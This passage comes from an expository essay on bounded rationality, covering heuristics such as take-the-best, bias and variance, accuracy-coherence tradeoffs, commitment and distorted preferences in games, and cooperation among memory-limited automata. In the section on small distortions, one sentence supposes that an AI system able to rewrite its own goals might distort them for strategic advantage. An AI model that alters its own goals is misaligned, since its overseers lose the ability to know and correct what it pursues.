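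The theory also offers a defence of the people in Simon's example who guessed X about 70% of the time and were right only 58% of the time. Someone who imagines the next symbol once and bets on what she imagined will guess this way. Suppose imagining a symbol takes one unit of time and making a guess takes three. If she imagines one symbol per guess, she earns an average of 0.58 rewards every four units. If she imagines three and follows the majority, she is right 61% of the time, but each guess takes six units, so she earns less per unit of time. Lieder and Griffiths cite a more general calculation in which a single sample is best whenever acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. They also cite studies in which people moved towards always choosing the likelier option as the payments rose. The defence works only if saving time lets her make more guesses. If the experimenter sets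 the pace, it doesn't, and the habit can be justified only by its results in other situations.

### What the designer has to know

Which program is best depends on the problems it will face. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, supports bounded optimality as a goal but points out that it isn't obvious which problems to include, and that the designer's beliefs about them may be completely wrong. Russell and Subramanian's universal program protects against a wrong guess about deadlines but not about how legible the letters will be. When an agent has many tasks, the best program for all of them together may not be the best for any one of them, because time and memory saved on one task are available for the others. Das advises testing agents on problems as close as possible to those they would meet in real use.

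Psychologists can't choose the environment that shaped the mind, so they have to guess it. When critics pointed to failures of human memory, Lieder and Griffiths replied that memory may suit the problems our ancestors faced better than modern ones such as memorising a ten-digit number. That may be true, but researchers who can adjust their assumptions about both the environment and the mind's limits after seeing the data could make almost any error look optimal. To guard against this, Lieder and Griffiths ask researchers to measure mental limits independently where possible, and otherwise to test a model on phenomena it was not designed to explain. They also accept that the successes of their method show only that optimality is a useful assumption, not that people are optimal.

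Even when the designer knows the range of problems, finding the best program may be too hard. John Binder showed that when the deadline is uncertain, any algorithm that learns about it only by asking for its probability at particular times needs an exponential number of questions in the worst case. Designing an agent that learns is even harder. Das imagines an agent, Mary, who sees 100 examples one at a time, predicts a yes-or-no fact about each, and learns the right answer after every guess. Fully updating her credences would take too much computation, and none of the many practical learning methods is clearly best across all subjects.

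Das concedes that bounded optimality moves the burden of rationality to the designer without removing it. He replies that it makes more sense for a designer to face a hard problem once than for an agent to face one at every decision. When designers can't find the best program, he recommends the best one known, which is the one they would choose if they had to hand over their own affairs to a program. This is sensible engineering, but it gives up the guarantee that made bounded optimality attractive, because the best known program may be far from the best possible one and the designer may have no way to tell.

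### Limits that the agent can change

The definition treats the machine as fixed, but agents can change some of their own limits. Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, express this by making an agent's future limits depend on its present computations:

B(t+1) = L(c(t), B(t), E).

B(t) stands for the agent's limits at time t, c(t) for the mental operations it performs then, E for its environment and L for the effect of learning. People can get better at doing two tasks at once by learning to represent the tasks separately. They can hold more visual features in memory by grouping them, although they recall each feature less precisely. Rats have given up immediate rewards to learn faster. An agent that chose the best heuristic for each decision under its present limits, ignoring the effect on later decisions, would never practise the piano.

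Some limits may be worth having. Musslick and Masís suggest that people cannot follow two conversations at once because both tasks use the same representation of language. Separate representations would remove the conflict but make language slower to learn, and people need to learn a language quickly more often than they need to follow two conversations.

Bounded optimality can accommodate all this if M includes only what the agent cannot change and V measures success over its whole life. Lieder and Griffiths' most general formula scores a whole life, and they say the value of a single decision should include what the agent learns from it for later decisions. Scoring a whole life makes the optimisation problem much harder. Russell and Subramanian expected that an agent that learns might have no stable best program. If its program was too small, it would have to plan over a shorter period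 and rewrite itself as it became obsolete.

### Software agents with a budget

Work on software agents in 2026 makes the limits explicit. These agents use language models to carry out tasks in many steps, and each step takes time and costs money. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives an agent a fixed allowance of tool calls and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and aims for the most accurate answers within it. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent divides a fixed budget among calls to worker models. It gets a message after using each tenth of the budget, and an instruction to finish when the budget is nearly gone. That instruction plays the same role as the arriving letter in the mail sorter.

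In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that such an agent is always deciding how much computation, money and human attention to spend on its next decision. Building on Simon's bounded rationality, he proposes judging its decisions by the information, time and resources it had. In much of this work, the agent allocates its budget as it runs, which is a form of metalevel reasoning. Russell and Subramanian would judge such reasoning by whether a program that includes it does better than one that doesn't on the same budget.

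*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that extra computation can make agents built on language models worse off, even leaving aside the resources it uses. Theorists had generally assumed this could not happen, because an agent can ignore the result of the extra computation. A designer therefore can't assume that a larger budget will produce better decisions. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes an experiment to measure the effect, in which researchers would vary the budget at random while keeping the model and the problem the same.

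Agents can also use their limited resources to change their own limits. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) considers agents that do extra work now to build something that makes later decisions easier. It judges whether this work is worthwhile by comparing entire courses of action, counting the computation the agent uses to choose what to build and keep.

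## Simple rules and inconsistent beliefs that do better

Most defences of simple rules, like Lieder and Griffiths' account of anchoring, hold that the rules sacrifice some accuracy to save effort. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) went further and argued that, beyond a certain point, more information or computation can make judgements less accurate even when it takes no extra effort. They called such cases less-is-more effects.

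### A contest between simple and complex rules

Much of their evidence concerns a heuristic called take-the-best, which people can use to judge which of two cities has more inhabitants. The judge starts with a list of cues, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the major league. She ranks them by validity, which is the share of correct answers a cue has given in past comparisons where it favoured one city. She then goes down the list to the first cue that favours one city and picks that city. In tallying, another simple rule, the judge counts the cues in favour of each city and weights them equally.

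In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared both heuristics with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights the cues to best fit the known cases. They used 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, half of them from a textbook on regression. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, given cues such as their writing scores. Each method learned from part of the data and then predicted the rest.

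Regression fitted the known cases better than either heuristic. On new cases, though, take-the-best was the most accurate on average, followed by tallying and then regression. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues per judgement, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences of decision theorists to guess the result, the experienced ones consistently predicted that take-the-best would be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than regression.

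Regression may have been too easy to beat. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer 2012) therefore reports a comparison of take-the-best with more sophisticated learning programs on four of the same data sets, including house prices and the lifespans of mammals. Take-the-best did better for most sample sizes. Brighton also tried a version of take-the-best that ranks each cue by what it adds to the cues above it. Because two cues often carry the same information, this should be an improvement. It took more computation, however, and did no better than the sophisticated programs.

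### Bias and variance

Suppose a forecaster records London's temperature on 30 days of the year and draws a curve through the readings to predict the other days. A very flexible curve fits the 30 readings more closely than a simple one, but it also follows the chance ups and downs on those days, so it predicts the rest of the year badly. In Gigerenzer and Brighton's example, the best predictions came from a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4.

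Statisticians divide a method's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average answer over all the samples it might have received. Variance measures how much the answers differ from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

Estimating an unknown mean shows the trade-off between bias and variance. The target is the mean itself, so noise adds nothing to the error. Suppose an agent has a sample whose average has variance 1. If it reports that average, its estimate has no bias, and its expected squared error is 1 whatever the true mean is. If it ignores the data and always guesses 0, its estimate has no variance, and its squared error is the square of the true mean. That error is 0.25 when the true mean is 0.5 and 4 when the true mean is 2. Always guessing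 0 does better only when the true mean is between -1 and 1.

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that whether a heuristic is good or bad depends on the environment, so researchers should ask which environments each one suits. They call this the study of ecological rationality. Tallying, for example, tends to do well when the cues overlap, together explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, and there are at most ten cases to learn from per cue. Take-the-best can fail even where theory seems to favour it. In one artificial environment with unrelated cues, it had no bias but did worse than the version that takes overlap into account. In another, where every cue was closely tied to the outcome, it did better than that version. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both environments.

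### The Bayesian reply

An ideally rational agent would also adjust the sample average, because it combines the sample with its prior, which is its credences about the mean before it sees any data. Suppose its prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with variance v, and the errors in the sample also follow a bell curve. Its best estimate is then the sample average multiplied by v/(v + 1), and it expects a squared error of v/(v + 1). If v is 1, it halves the sample average and expects a squared error of 0.5. It would expect a squared error of 1 from either the unadjusted average or a constant guess of 0.

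As v falls from infinity towards 0, the prior gets stronger and the estimate moves from the sample average towards the constant guess. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that tallying and take-the-best also lie at the extreme end of such a range. For tallying, they used a prior that pulls the weight of every cue towards 0. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink, but they also become more nearly equal. Only their relative size affects which of two cities the method picks, so with an infinitely strong prior it makes the same choices as tallying.

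Parpart and colleagues then tested the whole range of prior strengths on the 20 data sets from the earlier contest. A prior of medium strength beat tallying on all 20, regardless of how many cases the model learned from. They conclude that it is better to give information less weight than to ignore it. Regression also beat tallying in this test. They attribute this to having given every model the direction of each cue in advance, whereas in the original contest regression had to learn the directions and could get them wrong. The amount of data also matters. In their analysis of house prices, take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 cases but lost when both learned from 100.

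Defenders of heuristics had already accepted part of this. Brighton and Gigerenzer cite ridge regression, which the tallying model builds on, as another case where bias improves predictions. They answer that an organism doesn't know what process generates its observations, so if it optimises, it has to optimise something that is partly wrong. The table shows the risk with an agent whose prior has a variance of 0.25 and who reports a fifth of the sample average.

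| Estimate | Expected squared error if the true mean is 0.5 | Expected squared error if the true mean is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The sample average | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Half the sample average | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| A fifth of the sample average | 0.20 | 2.60 |

This agent beats both simple rules when the true mean is 0.5, but when the true mean is 2, it would have done much better to report the plain average. Parpart and colleagues found which strength of prior worked best by trying the whole range on test cases. An agent can estimate the right strength from its own past, but that estimate will have its own variance.

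The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Less-is-more effects show that a limited agent that lacks a suitable prior can lose accuracy by copying what an ideal agent does with evidence, such as weighing every cue. This doesn't mean that an ideal agent would gain by discarding information, since by its own credences it never expects to gain that way.

Some heuristics may even approximate the ideal with little computation. In an experiment in *The ABC of heuristics* (2026), people watched the parts of a system switch on at different times and judged which parts affected which. A model that made approximate Bayesian inferences from simple counts matched their judgements at least as well as fully Bayesian models and earlier heuristics did. This is evidence about how people think, but it doesn't show how accurate their judgements are.

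### Trading coherence for accuracy

Take-the-best is coherent in that it never ranks three cities in a circle, but other useful rules are not coherent. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argued that well-adapted rules can produce incoherent judgements and that coherence is not a universal benchmark of rationality. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, went further, arguing that bounded agents often have to give up some coherence to become more accurate or make better decisions.

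His first example is a buyer choosing between three cars. Car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. A buyer who always takes the cheapest car, and looks at safety only to break ties, is consistent, but she will accept a much more dangerous car to save a few dollars. Thorstad suggests that she instead choose the safer car whenever the prices differ by less than $1,000. She then prefers A to B and B to C, because the first car in each pair is safer and costs less than $1,000 more. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so she prefers C to A, and her preferences form a cycle.

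The buyer could coherently improve on choosing the cheapest car by subtracting $500 per star from each price. The three cars then come to $17,000, $17,350 and $17,300, so she ranks A first, C second and B last. Thorstad replies to such suggestions that a bounded agent often can't consider all the available information. That is hard to believe when the agent is comparing three cars on two features, but more plausible when a choice involves dozens of features.

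The same thing can happen with judgements. Someone comparing cities might check cues until one city leads by two, so that a single misleading cue can't decide the result. Suppose city C beats both A and B on the most valid cue, where A and B tie. The next cue ranks them B, C, A, and three more rank them A, B, C. She will judge C larger than A after two cues, B larger than C after four, and A larger than B after five. Thorstad expects this rule to be more accurate than take-the-best, because it turns into tallying as the required lead grows, and tallying often does about as well as regression. But take-the-best beat both tallying and regression in the contest on 20 data sets, so his example shows the loss of coherence more clearly than the gain in accuracy.

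### Variety and complexity

According to Thorstad, the tradeoff arises because bounded agents use a variety of strategies, some of them complex. No heuristic works for every problem, but an agent with several can usually find one that fits. However, different strategies may give different answers to the same problem.

A shopper compares two cereals carefully, chooses the muesli over the granola, and then buys the muesli every week out of habit. Over the months, the muesli boxes get smaller and more expensive. Eventually she compares the cereals again and switches to the granola, although neither has changed since the week before. Her choices in those two weeks reveal opposite preferences. (Thorstad adds a ten-cent discount on the cereal she turns down, to show that she isn't just indifferent.) She could keep her preferences consistent by applying one quick rule every week, such as buying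 the higher-quality cereal, but then she would keep buying the muesli after it had become a bad deal.

Thorstad's second version of the story is less open to the objection that buying out of habit reveals no preference. The shopper is now buying for her Aunt Edna, and each week she either recalls her earlier belief about which cereal Edna would prefer or works it out again. One week she judges that Edna would prefer the muesli, and the next week the granola, while also believing that Edna's preference hasn't changed. These three judgements can't all be true. If she had kept to a quick rule, she would have gone on believing, consistently but falsely, that Edna would prefer the muesli.

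Complexity leads to incoherence for a related reason. An agent that can use more information has to choose what to consult each time, as the car buyer did when she looked at safety only if the prices were close. An agent capable of careful thought has to ration it. Either way, the agent may treat the same option differently on different occasions. Thorstad developed this argument in *The complexity-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, a separate paper for the journal *Mind*.

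People have at times violated nearly every axiom of logic, probability and decision theory, but, as Thorstad writes in *Accuracy and Coherence*, an incoherent rat is a noteworthy finding, and nobody has credibly documented incoherence in plants. If rationality were only coherence, humans would be the least rational creatures on the planet. He suggests that humans accept more incoherence in return for better judgements and decisions. The comparison between species is weak evidence on its own, because researchers can test people on many rules that they can't test on rats.

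All of this is consistent with the theorems behind Staffel's case for approximating coherence, which show that moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences always improves accuracy. Those theorems compare sets of credences, not the methods an agent uses to arrive at them. A bounded agent usually has to change how it thinks to make its credences more coherent, and the new way of thinking may be less accurate overall.

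Anyone who says that bounded agents should be as coherent as possible therefore has a difficult choice. They can treat coherence as a requirement of one kind of rationality and admit that agents often ought to do something else. They can insist on coherence no matter how much worse agents do as a result, and explain why anyone should want to be rational in that sense. Or they can weigh coherence against accuracy, but then they need to say how much accuracy a given amount of coherence is worth, which Thorstad leaves open.

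### Checking new evidence for coherence

Paying attention to coherence can also make beliefs more accurate. Justin and Trpin (2025), in *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering*, simulated agents that reject new evidence when it makes their picture of the world less coherent. Here "coherence" means how well a set of claims fit together, rather than obedience to the rules of probability, which all their agents follow. One of their measures divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If clouds and rain each have a probability of 0.5 and occur together with a probability of 0.4, the measure gives 0.4/0.25, or 1.6, compared with 1 for unrelated claims.

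The simulated world has four features: clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. The agents know which features influence which, but have to learn the probabilities. In each of 50 rounds they receive 100 observations and work out new probabilities. An ordinary agent always adopts the new ones. A filtering agent first finds the most likely state of the world, such as cloudy and rainy with the sprinkler off and the grass wet. It adopts the new probabilities only if this state is at least as coherent as the one it previously thought most likely.

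Random errors in the evidence made filtering more useful. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin measure the distance between an agent's probabilities and the true ones. When 30% of the observed values were wrong and the agents started close to the truth, the ordinary agent ended up 0.59 further from the truth than the filtering agent. When they started with much less accurate beliefs, the gap was 0.12. With 5% of the values wrong, filtering made almost no difference to agents that started close to the truth and slightly harmed the others.

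When the evidence was systematically biased, by contrast, filtering never helped on average. Some observations came from a false version of the world, as if a sprinkler factory were playing down how often rain wets the grass. Filtering did most harm to agents with inaccurate starting beliefs, although the largest gap was only 0.14. In some runs, the filtering agent moved away from the truth while the ordinary agent approached it. Justin and Trpin first suggested that biased evidence can suggest a more coherent picture than the true one, which leads the agent to start rejecting good evidence. In the later paper, they made the most likely state less coherent in the false world than in the true one, and filtering still did harm.

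Trpin and Justin point to similar successes and failures in science. In 2011 physicists doubted a measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light because it conflicted with relativity, and a faulty cable connection turned out to have caused the error. But Robert Millikan's slightly wrong value for the charge of the electron, published in 1913, remained in use for decades, partly because researchers dismissed better measurements that disagreed with it.

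The filter seems to help mainly by making agents cautious. Under heavy noise, both kinds of agent moved towards the same false beliefs, but the filtering agent moved more slowly. The simulations compared only these two, so they don't show whether an agent that learned more slowly without checking coherence would have done as well. An ideally rational agent that knew the error rate wouldn't need the filter. If 30% of the values are wrong, an event that happens 80% of the time appears in 62% of the observations (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and the agent can work backwards from 62% to 80%. To correct for a biased source in the same way, it would have to know how often the source misleads it and in which direction.

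## Gaining from commitments and distorted preferences

Take-the-best and the coherence filter make up for an agent's limits, but even an agent without limits can do badly when it deals with others. Other agents can predict what an ideal maximiser will do and exploit it, so it may gain by ceasing to be an ideal maximiser.

### Threats, drugs and promises

Suppose the players in an ultimatum game have $100 to divide. A responder who cares only about money will accept $1, and a proposer who knows this will offer $1. The responder can threaten to refuse anything below $50, but he will ignore her, since carrying out the threat would only cost her money. If something forced her to refuse offers below $50, and he knew about it, he would offer $50 and she would never have to refuse anything.

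The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a buyer gains by making some of his own options worse. A house is worth $20,000 to him and no more than $10,000 to anyone else. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. He can then show the seller that any higher price would leave him worse off than not buying, so she does best to sell at $16,000.

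But the seller can do the same. If she has already committed to refusing anything under $19,000, there is no sale and both lose. A commitment helps only if the other side sees it in time and hasn't made a conflicting one. When a binding threat fails, the person who made it has to carry it out, even though doing so harms them.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a case where irrationality serves as a commitment. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens a safe full of gold. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the family to stop them from describing his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious. The man swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He then begs the robber to keep torturing him and to kill the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him,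 so the robber can only flee.

Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit insists that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". One might object that a drugged man isn't really choosing, in which case the example shows only that it can help to stop being an agent for a while. This objection doesn't apply to Kate, a writer in another of Parfit's examples. She wants her books to be good so strongly that she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She does this voluntarily and believes that it is irrational, but she would be worse off with a weaker desire, because her work would bore her. Kate benefits from having the desire, though, whereas the robbed man benefits from the robber's response.

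The philosopher David Gauthier made a more general case in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two ideal maximisers who play once both defect and get 1 each. Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates with players it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other therefore cooperate and get 2 each.

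Gauthier did not assume that people can read each other perfectly. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other, and q the probability that an ordinary maximiser successfully passes itself off as one. With the payoffs above, the average scores are

constrained maximiser: 1 + r × p − (1 − r) × q

ordinary maximiser: 1 + 2 × r × q

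Suppose p is 0.8, q is 0.2 and half the population is constrained. Constrained maximisers then average 1.3 and ordinary ones 1.2. If q rises to 0.3, ordinary maximisers do better, averaging 1.3 against 1.25. They also do better if q stays at 0.2 but only a tenth of the population is constrained, averaging 1.04 against 0.90. Constrained maximisation therefore does better only when players are fairly good at detecting cheats and there are enough trustworthy partners.

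Parfit examined a similar argument about promises. He first worried that it may be best to appear trustworthy while secretly breaking promises, so he supposed that cheap lie detectors had made everyone transparent. It would then be rational to become trustworthy. Gauthier further concluded that when a disposition is rational to have, the acts it leads to are also rational, and this conclusion is the most disputed part of his theory.

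Parfit thinks arguments of this kind fail. Suppose that rationality means serving one's own interests, and that by this standard people should make themselves believe, with a hypnotist's help if necessary, that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is against their interests. If this theory of rationality is true, the new belief contradicts it and must be false. If the theory is false, a recommendation based on it is no evidence that the belief is true. On Parfit's view, the constrained maximiser gains from its disposition but still acts irrationally each time it passes up the extra point.

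### Why small distortions help

A slight change in what an agent wants can have a similar effect to drastic measures like drugs and binding contracts. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that for almost every game and almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player.

They suppose that each player tries to maximise

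perceived payoff = actual payoff + B(own action, other player's action, τ).

The term B is the distortion, and the number τ is its strength. When τ is 0, B is 0 and the player cares only about its actual payoff. If B is τ times the other player's payoff, a positive τ represents altruism and a negative one represents spite. Other choices of B can represent overconfidence or a concern for status. The two players reach an equilibrium, where each one's action maximizes its perceived payoff given the other's action. Heifetz and colleagues then measure each player's success by its actual payoff.

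A small increase in τ changes a player's actual payoff in two ways:

change in payoff = (effect of own action on payoff) × (change in own action) + (effect of other's action on payoff) × (change in other's action)

An undistorted player has already chosen the action that maximises its payoff, so a slight change in that action has almost no effect on the payoff, and the first product is zero. The second product usually isn't, because the other player sees the distortion and adjusts. If slightly increasing τ would lower the player's payoff, slightly decreasing it would raise the payoff, so a player who would be hurt by slight altruism would benefit from slight spite.

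"Almost every" allows for exceptions, such as games where the other player's action doesn't affect the payoff, but a tiny change in the payoffs would remove them. A more important restriction is that actions must vary continuously, like prices or quantities. In a choice between two options, a slight distortion may not change anyone's behaviour.

The players don't have to distort their own preferences. The theorem also implies that a player can usually gain by hiring a delegate who wants something slightly different, as when a firm's owner pays the manager partly for sales, and an AI system able to rewrite its own goals might do so for the same reason. Nor does anyone have to plan the distortion. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition removes firms that fail to maximise profit. Heifetz and colleagues show that if agents with higher actual payoffs multiply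 at the expense of the others, the population generally won't end up consisting of payoff maximisers. (Investors with mistaken beliefs are a separate case, since a small investor's beliefs hardly affect how others trade.)

### Two firms in one market

Heifetz and colleagues work out the effect for pairs of competitors in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007). In the simplest version, two firms make the same product at no cost, and each chooses how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output. If firm A produces x and firm B produces y, A's profit is x(1 − x − y), which is highest when x = (1 − y)/2. When both firms maximize profit this way, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

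Now suppose that A acts as if every unit brought in an extra amount t. Its best output by this standard is (1 + t − y)/2. B knows this and still maximises its actual profit. In equilibrium A produces (1 + 2t)/3, B produces (1 − t)/3 and the price is (1 − t)/3, so A's actual profit is

(1 + 2t)(1 − t)/9.

A's profit is highest, at 0.125, when t is 0.25. B's profit then falls to 0.0625. A produces 0.5, the same output it would choose if it could publicly commit to an output before B decided.

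A small distortion shows how the theorem works. When t is 0.02, A would lose only 0.0001 if B kept its output at 1/3, but B reduces its output, so A gains about 0.002. The direct loss grows with the square of t, so once t passes 0.5, A earns less than it would with no distortion.

B can also adopt a distortion. Its best reply to A's 0.25 is about 0.19, and A's best reply to that is about 0.20. If both keep adjusting, each settles on 0.2. Each then produces 0.4, the price falls to 0.2, and each earns only 0.08.

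| A's distortion | B's distortion | A's output | B's output | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.071 | 0.124 |

Both firms would be better off if neither had a distortion, but if only one gave up its distortion, its profit would drop from 0.08 to 0.071. The theorem implies that a player gains from a distortion when the other has none, but not that players gain when everyone has one.

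Distorted preferences sometimes benefit both agents. Suppose that two neighbouring shops attract customers for each other, so that a shop earns x(1 + 0.5y − x) when it chooses effort x and its neighbour chooses effort y. Undistorted shops earn about 0.444 each. The formula in the companion paper implies that selection leads both shops to a distortion of about 0.09, and each then earns about 0.463. Each shop's optimism encourages the other to work harder, which helps both.

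The extra amount t can represent a false belief or a preference. A firm might overestimate demand, which an ideally rational agent with the same evidence would not do. Or its manager might enjoy running a large business. Her preferences, like those of the responder who refuses an unfair offer, are then distorted only when measured against money.

### Whether others can see it

The argument so far assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. If B couldn't tell that A's preferences were distorted, it would have no reason to cut its output, and A would only lose from the distortion. Several economists have shown that when players never observe each other's preferences, a population of payoff maximisers is stable.

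Some distortion remains even when firms observe each other's preferences in only a fraction of their encounters, a case Heifetz and colleagues consider. Applied to the two-firm market, their formula puts the final distortion at 0.2 if firms always observe each other's preferences, about 0.105 if they do half the time, and about 0.02 if they do a tenth of the time. The same figures hold if preferences are always visible but a firm faces a rival only half or a tenth of the time. The model offers an explanation for the overconfidence that psychologists have found among entrepreneurs and managers. A good test would be whether people are less overconfident where nobody is watching or competing with them.

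A player would do best by appearing to have distorted preferences while maximising its payoff. If anyone could do this without a penalty, the others would stop believing what they saw and the advantage would disappear. The economist Robert Frank argued that deception often has drawbacks. Someone who never blushed when lying might also lack the automatic reactions that help people to escape danger. Heifetz and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of the gap between a firm's real distortion and its apparent one. In the two-firm market, if the cost is exactly that square, firms end up with a real distortion of about 0.163, which they exaggerate to about 0.204.

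### Stubborn players and mimics

B suffers from A's distortion because B adjusts its output in response. Suppose B instead always produces 1/3, whatever A wants. Against a distortion of 0.25, B earns about 0.069, more than the 0.0625 it gets by adjusting, and A's profit falls to about 0.095. If A knew B would behave this way, it would have no reason to adopt the distortion.

Most models of evolving preferences leave out such stubborn players. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a Center on Long-Term Risk paper by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, includes them. It studies altruism and spite in games like those above, with some players who best-respond to what they know of their opponents and others who always take a fixed action.

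DiGiovanni and colleagues find that distorted preferences lose their special status. In the two-firm market, for example, a firm that always produces 0.4 earns 0.08 against rivals with a distortion of 0.2. Those rivals also earn 0.08 against each other, so selection does not remove the newcomer. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in the class of games they study, populations with altruistic or spiteful preferences can persist, and so can a population that always plays the undistorted equilibrium. None of these populations reliably drives out every rival.

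Thinking also takes effort. If working out a best reply takes even slightly more effort than repeating a fixed action, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the undistorted equilibrium action, which in the two-firm market means always producing 1/3. Fixed-action players do as well as distorted ones and save the effort of thinking. As they spread, a distortion can influence fewer opponents.

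The result changes when agents play many different games. A player with fixed actions needs to learn one for each game, while a player with a single degree of altruism or spite can work out what to do in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of 10 agents playing two games, penalizing them for each distinct action or preference they stored. In one set of runs, players' actions helped each other in one game and harmed each other in the other. Without the penalty, most populations did about as badly as if they had always played the undistorted equilibrium. With a penalty of 0.0015, all of them settled on a single degree of altruism or spite. This gave the best total payoffs found when up to 70% of the games were harmful, but nearly the worst when 90% were.

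In that result, the storage penalty was 150 times the penalty for rational calculation. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that rational calculation uses resources mainly once, when an agent develops the ability, while special-purpose rules use them repeatedly, as the agent learns the rules and works out when each applies. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the resources each requires, and the result depends on them. The simulations also assume that agents know each other's preferences.

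Mimics are another threat to distorted preferences. In a market where every firm has a distortion of 0.2, each earns 0.08. A new kind of firm could behave like the others when it meets them, but produce only 0.25 when it meets its own kind. It would earn 0.08 against the others and 0.125 against its own kind, so it would spread. Game theorists call this the secret handshake. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya used the idea to show that, if any preferences are possible and everyone can observe them, a stable population can't miss out on payoffs that its members could have gained by acting together. This would rule out the spiteful populations and most of the altruistic ones.

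DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a mimic has to recognise different kinds of opponents and treat them differently, so it should face a larger penalty for complexity than a simpler player. They prove that in a single game this larger penalty keeps mimics from invading a population that always plays the undistorted equilibrium. They only conjecture that it would also protect altruistic or spiteful populations across many games.

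### Cooperation with limited memory

In these models, complexity costs determine which preferences survive. A limit on memory can also help players without changing their preferences.

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times and both know when the game will end. In the last round, neither can gain from building trust, so both defect. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so two ideally rational players score 100 points each when they could have had 200. In experiments, people don't defect all the time.

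The game theorist Abraham Neyman offered an explanation in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players still maximise their own payoffs, but each must choose a strategy that a finite automaton, a small machine with a fixed number of internal states, can carry out. The machine's current state determines its move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. A machine that cooperates until the other player defects, and defects from then on, needs only two states.

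If both players use this machine, they cooperate throughout and score 200 each. A player could score 201 by defecting only in the last round, but a machine needs 100 states to count to round 100. If machines are limited to 99 states, one playing against a steady cooperator can first defect no later than round 99. It then gains a point in that round but loses one in round 100, when the other machine retaliates, so it still scores 200. Defecting earlier is worse. Neither player can therefore gain by switching to another machine, and each scores twice as much as an ideally rational player would against another.

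Neyman's theorem also covers machines with far more states than the game has rounds. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states that for any whole number k and any sufficiently long game of T rounds, there is an equilibrium with average payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation if both players' limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states. Players with more states than rounds could count the rounds, so the equilibrium has to use up their memory. They begin with a long, varied series of moves that each must remember and follow correctly later, which leaves too few states for counting.

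The advantage disappears if both players' memories are large enough. Neyman shows that once their limits grow exponentially with the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as for unlimited players. But the advantage remains if just one player's limit is smaller than that, according to his later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. An exponential limit is enormous unless the game is very short. Neyman remarks that writing down the number of possible strategies in a 100-round game would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

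Russell and Subramanian regard the theorem as a result about bounded optimality in which memory is limited rather than speed. Two programs that are each the best reply to the other can cooperate even when the best individual moves would be to defect. The players do better than unlimited players because neither can carry out the strategy that would have destroyed their cooperation. They have not distorted their preferences or failed to maximise anything within their power.

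The theorem shows that such players can cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, because constant defection remains an equilibrium. Ho's *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs* simulates the evolution of limited players. Cooperation often emerged in populations that began by defecting, but it broke down when Ho penalised machines for their size. A likely reason is that a machine surrounded by cooperators never uses the state it keeps for retaliation. Dropping that state reduces the machine's penalty but leaves it with no defence against the next defector.

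## Whether a rational procedure can produce an irrational act

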